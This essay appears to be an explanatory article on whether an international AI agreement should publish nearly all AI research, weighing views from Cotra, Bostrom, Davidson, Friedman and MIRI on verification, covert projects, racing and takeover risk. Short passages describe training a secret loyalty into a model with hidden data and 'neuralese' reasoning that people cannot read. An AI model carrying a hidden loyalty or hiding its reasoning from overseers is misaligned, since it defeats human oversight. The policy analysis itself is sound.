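Cotra also thinks that publishing nearly all AI research would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world will probably have to settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. But she adds that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

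More evidence would not always lead to better decisions. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* objects that people can still interpret ambiguous evidence to suit themselves, and that "Evidence does not enforce itself." No treaty can force a president to act on an unwelcome finding. Publication at least lets other people see that the president ignored it, which matters more in countries with free courts and elections.

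The project's researchers acknowledge another problem, which they call safety theatre. A company that had to publish every result might avoid experiments that could make its models look bad. Under filtered transparency, it would have to show the results only to auditors and perhaps other companies, so it might be more willing to look for problems. Outsiders could run some of the missing experiments, but the company's staff would often know best where to look.

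### Cheating, racing and concentrated power

Publishing the records would also make it harder to cheat in the monitored data centres. A company might learn how a small team of government auditors works and plan around it, but it could not predict every analysis that outsiders would try. Suppose the auditors have a 50% chance of noticing a forbidden training run, and 20 outside groups each have an independent 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them notices would be about 82%. The advantage would shrink if the records were false, because they would mislead everyone who read them. A run in a hidden data centre would leave no records to check.

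Publishing research could reduce racing by limiting what a company gains from a discovery. The project's researchers use the example of neuralese, reasoning in a form people cannot read. Many AI researchers would prefer to avoid it, but a company may develop it anyway for fear that a competitor will do so first. If every company could see the others' research, each would know that nobody was secretly working on neuralese, and a company that developed it would have to share the benefit immediately.

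Under confidential inspection, the same company could keep the method and might try to persuade the government that it was harmless. Publication has an advantage here, but it would not remove every reason to compete. Companies would still differ in their chips, data and customers, and a government might want a more capable model for military reasons whether or not its rival had one.

Publication could also spread power. More companies in more countries could catch up, so no single company or government would control all the best AI. It would be harder to give a model a secret loyalty to its maker, because records of its training would be public. If a company complained that a regulator was treating it unfairly, the public and the courts could judge the evidence for themselves.

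A dishonest company might need only a small set of examples to train a secret loyalty into a model, and could try to hide them in the closed database, where no human can view the data. Both governments would then need trustworthy software or AI systems to examine that data for them, which would bring back some of the problems of confidential inspection.

A much milder option would be for companies to resume publishing the kind of technical details they used to share voluntarily. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Scaling laws describe how a model's abilities depend on its computing power, data and design. Publishing such details again would help outsiders forecast progress without making every experiment public, but it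 would do little to expose cheating because companies would still choose what to publish.

### Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness

In 2017, years before Plan A, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that some kinds of openness could make a race more dangerous. The paper considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, but found the later effects much harder to judge.

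Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good for present and future generations. He was more doubtful about openness on source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. In a close enough race, the winner might have to avoid any safety method that caused delay or reduced performance.

Plan A would make public the kinds of information that worried Bostrom, but under an agreement that limits everyone's speed. While the agreement lasts, a small lead is much less dangerous, because the leader can take precautions without losing the race. If the agreement collapses, many developers would be almost level and would know it, a position that leads teams to cut corners in some of the race models. Publishing the same research without a working speed limit would create the same danger.

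Bostrom's distinction also suggests a partial alternative, in which developers publish their safety methods and what they train their models to do but keep most efficiency improvements secret. The two would be hard to separate cleanly, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for both safety and sales.

### Help for covert projects

A covert project could read the published research without publishing its own. The researchers who propose publication accept this, and they do not think better security would solve the problem, because algorithms are so hard to protect from the best intelligence agencies. They would mainly limit the discovery of dangerous new algorithms. They would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as methods that work only on very large clusters, software tailored to particular chips, or huge collections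 of training tasks.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make a breakdown of the agreement more dangerous. Companies could investigate new algorithms but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. The world would build up a public library of banned methods, and anyone who broke the agreement could start using all of them at once.

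Davidson worries more about chips. Plan A would pause most software progress around 2030 but allow computing power to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the scenario's own estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

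The last figure is probably too extreme. One of Davidson's readers pointed out that some experiments take a fixed amount of time, so extra chips cannot speed up every step. But even an explosion lasting several weeks would leave little time for public scrutiny. Having more people check the research would help most against a slow violation, such as a company gradually stretching a rule over several months.

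The plan relies on a threat to deter sudden violations. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its in Canada, where the other side could destroy them. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the rival country. Davidson doubts that either government would detect a violation fast enough, or be willing to act. By 2040, a government that acted might have to sacrifice most of its economy, because the other side could retaliate against its data centres and robot factories.

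He would rather begin by limiting chips and let software improve slowly, though he is not sure this would be safer. *Additional research for Plan A* replies that algorithms, unlike computing power, spread to covert projects. Plan A therefore limits algorithms and lets computing grow, so that most of the progress stays where inspectors can see it. This argument is strongest for small hidden projects and weaker for a government that openly breaks the deal and uses all its chips.

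Plan A's estimate, with 80% confidence, is that a competent covert Chinese project begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* gave the median as the equivalent of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and the author replied that the figure did not yet account for detection. The same reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the banned methods on its own.

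The harm from publishing methods depends on how easily a covert project could rediscover them. If rediscovery were easy, secrecy would not protect anyone for long, and publication would do less harm than it seems to. If it took years, publication would greatly help a project that already had a million chips.

### Misuse, property and the American lead

Plan A would keep the weights of advanced models away from criminals, partly by banning new advanced models with public weights. But anyone could read the published methods, including cheap ways to improve a finished model. They could also read how a model's safeguards work, unless those details were among the few things the agreement kept secret.

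In the scenario, data centres would also have to keep records when AI helps with dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry some of these records to safety researchers. Ordinary users could talk privately with less advanced models, with no record kept.

The blogger 1a3orn objected that governments would still have physical access to nearly all AI use, and that nothing would force them to respect the promised privacy. A co-author of the plan replied that it would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on public weights. He added that competition between many companies in many countries would protect users better than the current path. A plan can therefore make research almost completely public and still leave room for confidential government surveillance.

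Companies would lose the unpublished methods that set them apart. In the United States they might demand compensation, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by the Constitution. According to the scenario, the leading companies would probably oppose the plan. They would lose a great deal, and their investors bought shares on the assumption that the companies could keep what they discovered.

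Davidson worries more about the balance between countries. Under Plan A, China would come close to the United States in both computing and algorithms. If both sides then destroyed each other's exposed data centres, they would be left with the chips they had kept in protected storage. The United States would have ten times as many of these as China, compared with less than twice as many chips before the destruction. But China would still have the published algorithms, and probably the latest chip technology.

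He fears that a Chinese victory in a renewed race would lead to a single global dictator. He does not consider this a decisive objection to Plan A, because he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance. An American-led race could also end in a dictatorship, and people who fear that outcome equally would not consider the loss of the American lead bad in itself.

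### Would Washington or Beijing sign?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of dangerous AI is not enough to make the United States and China accept the same deal. Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to contain it.

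Friedman also doubts that either country could do its part. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more outside experts, but its president cannot simply reorganise private companies and bind future governments for ten years. The plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing, but much of the verification technology it needs is unfinished, and some of the work has not begun.

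Friedman reports that the plan's individual authors put the chance of such a deal at between 3% and 15%, and that their analysis gives it about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Together, these figures imply only about a 2% to 8% chance that the deal happens and lasts ten years without being seriously weakened.

The risk of collapse matters more for a publication agreement than for an inspection agreement, because published methods stay public after the agreement ends. Inspectors would go home, though they would remember some of what they saw. An American president who thought a publication agreement had an even chance of failing would have to treat the loss of secrets as almost certain and the lasting benefit as uncertain.

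1a3orn made a different objection, that the deal lacks a procedure for settling disagreements. Governments could see a worrying experiment but would have no set way to decide whether to ban it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter summed this up by asking which president would shout louder. In one part of the scenario, countries do decide by majority vote, weighted by bargaining power. Countries that could destroy each other's data centres would probably want clearer rules before signing.

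1a3orn also questioned whether China would feel any need for the deal, since it was perhaps eight months behind in AI models and ahead in many other industries. In reply, one of the authors said they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design. He argued that even with little structure, shared information and a credible threat would improve on the present race. He accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more reason to.

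That last reply is reasonable, but it means a deal is possible only in the narrow case where the leading country fears losing its lead enough to trade it away and the country behind doubts it can catch up without one. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as advance notice of certain activities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, and shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities. These would require much less publication, and either side could stop if the other cheated.

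### Banning the research instead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers believe nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, proposes to prevent much of the research that Plan A would publish. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models.

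Smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations, would need approval in advance. The treaty's technical staff could examine all the training code and data, at the training site if necessary, with a log kept of what they opened. American and Chinese inspectors on the site would have to approve the run in writing and could not take any data away. They would also check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

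Under the treaty, inspection would conflict less with secrecy, because a rival who reads code made up of approved methods learns little about how to build a better model, and nobody would be training a frontier model whose secrets could leak. The technical body would still pass all the information it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so the arrangement would mainly keep information from the public and other countries.

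The treaty would also ban research that could bring superintelligence much closer or make violations harder to detect. Countries would have to prohibit funding, teaching or publishing this research. MIRI's researchers say they dislike restricting science but see no alternative, because better algorithms would gradually make any limit on computing power ineffective. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

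At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years. The treaty would let people own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. By MIRI's figures, those chips would need two years for the original training run but about three days for the improved one. Publishing new algorithms would therefore weaken the limits on computing every year, unless the improvements worked only on very large clusters.

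A research ban would be harder to check than a limit on large data centres. To check compliance, MIRI suggests interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of many of them. But a handful of people with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI, and an interviewer cannot easily tell what someone has been thinking about.

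Countries would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's governing council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other country would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, whom the treaty promises protection and asylum.

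*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists serious drawbacks of the treaty it proposes. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might still leak sensitive information, and governments could misuse their new powers. MIRI's researchers accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

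Readers of *AI 2040* have argued over a stricter version of the same idea, in which governments would punish researchers for sharing advances in AI. One reader noted that much of the field's progress came from companies giving away discoveries, including the transformer, and wanted secrecy to slow everyone down. China and the United States would place officials in each other's laboratories, but neither side would publish. A defender of the *AI 2040* plan replied that if somebody then discovered a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know, and either could use it in secret.

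The reader agreed that this would be extremely dangerous but thought it better than telling the whole world. One of the plan's authors answered that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Much of their disagreement depends on whether superintelligence can be built cheaply. If it can, publication could be a disaster, and even the two governments might be unable to control it. If superintelligence needs enormous data centres, outsiders could read about a new method but lack the means to use it.
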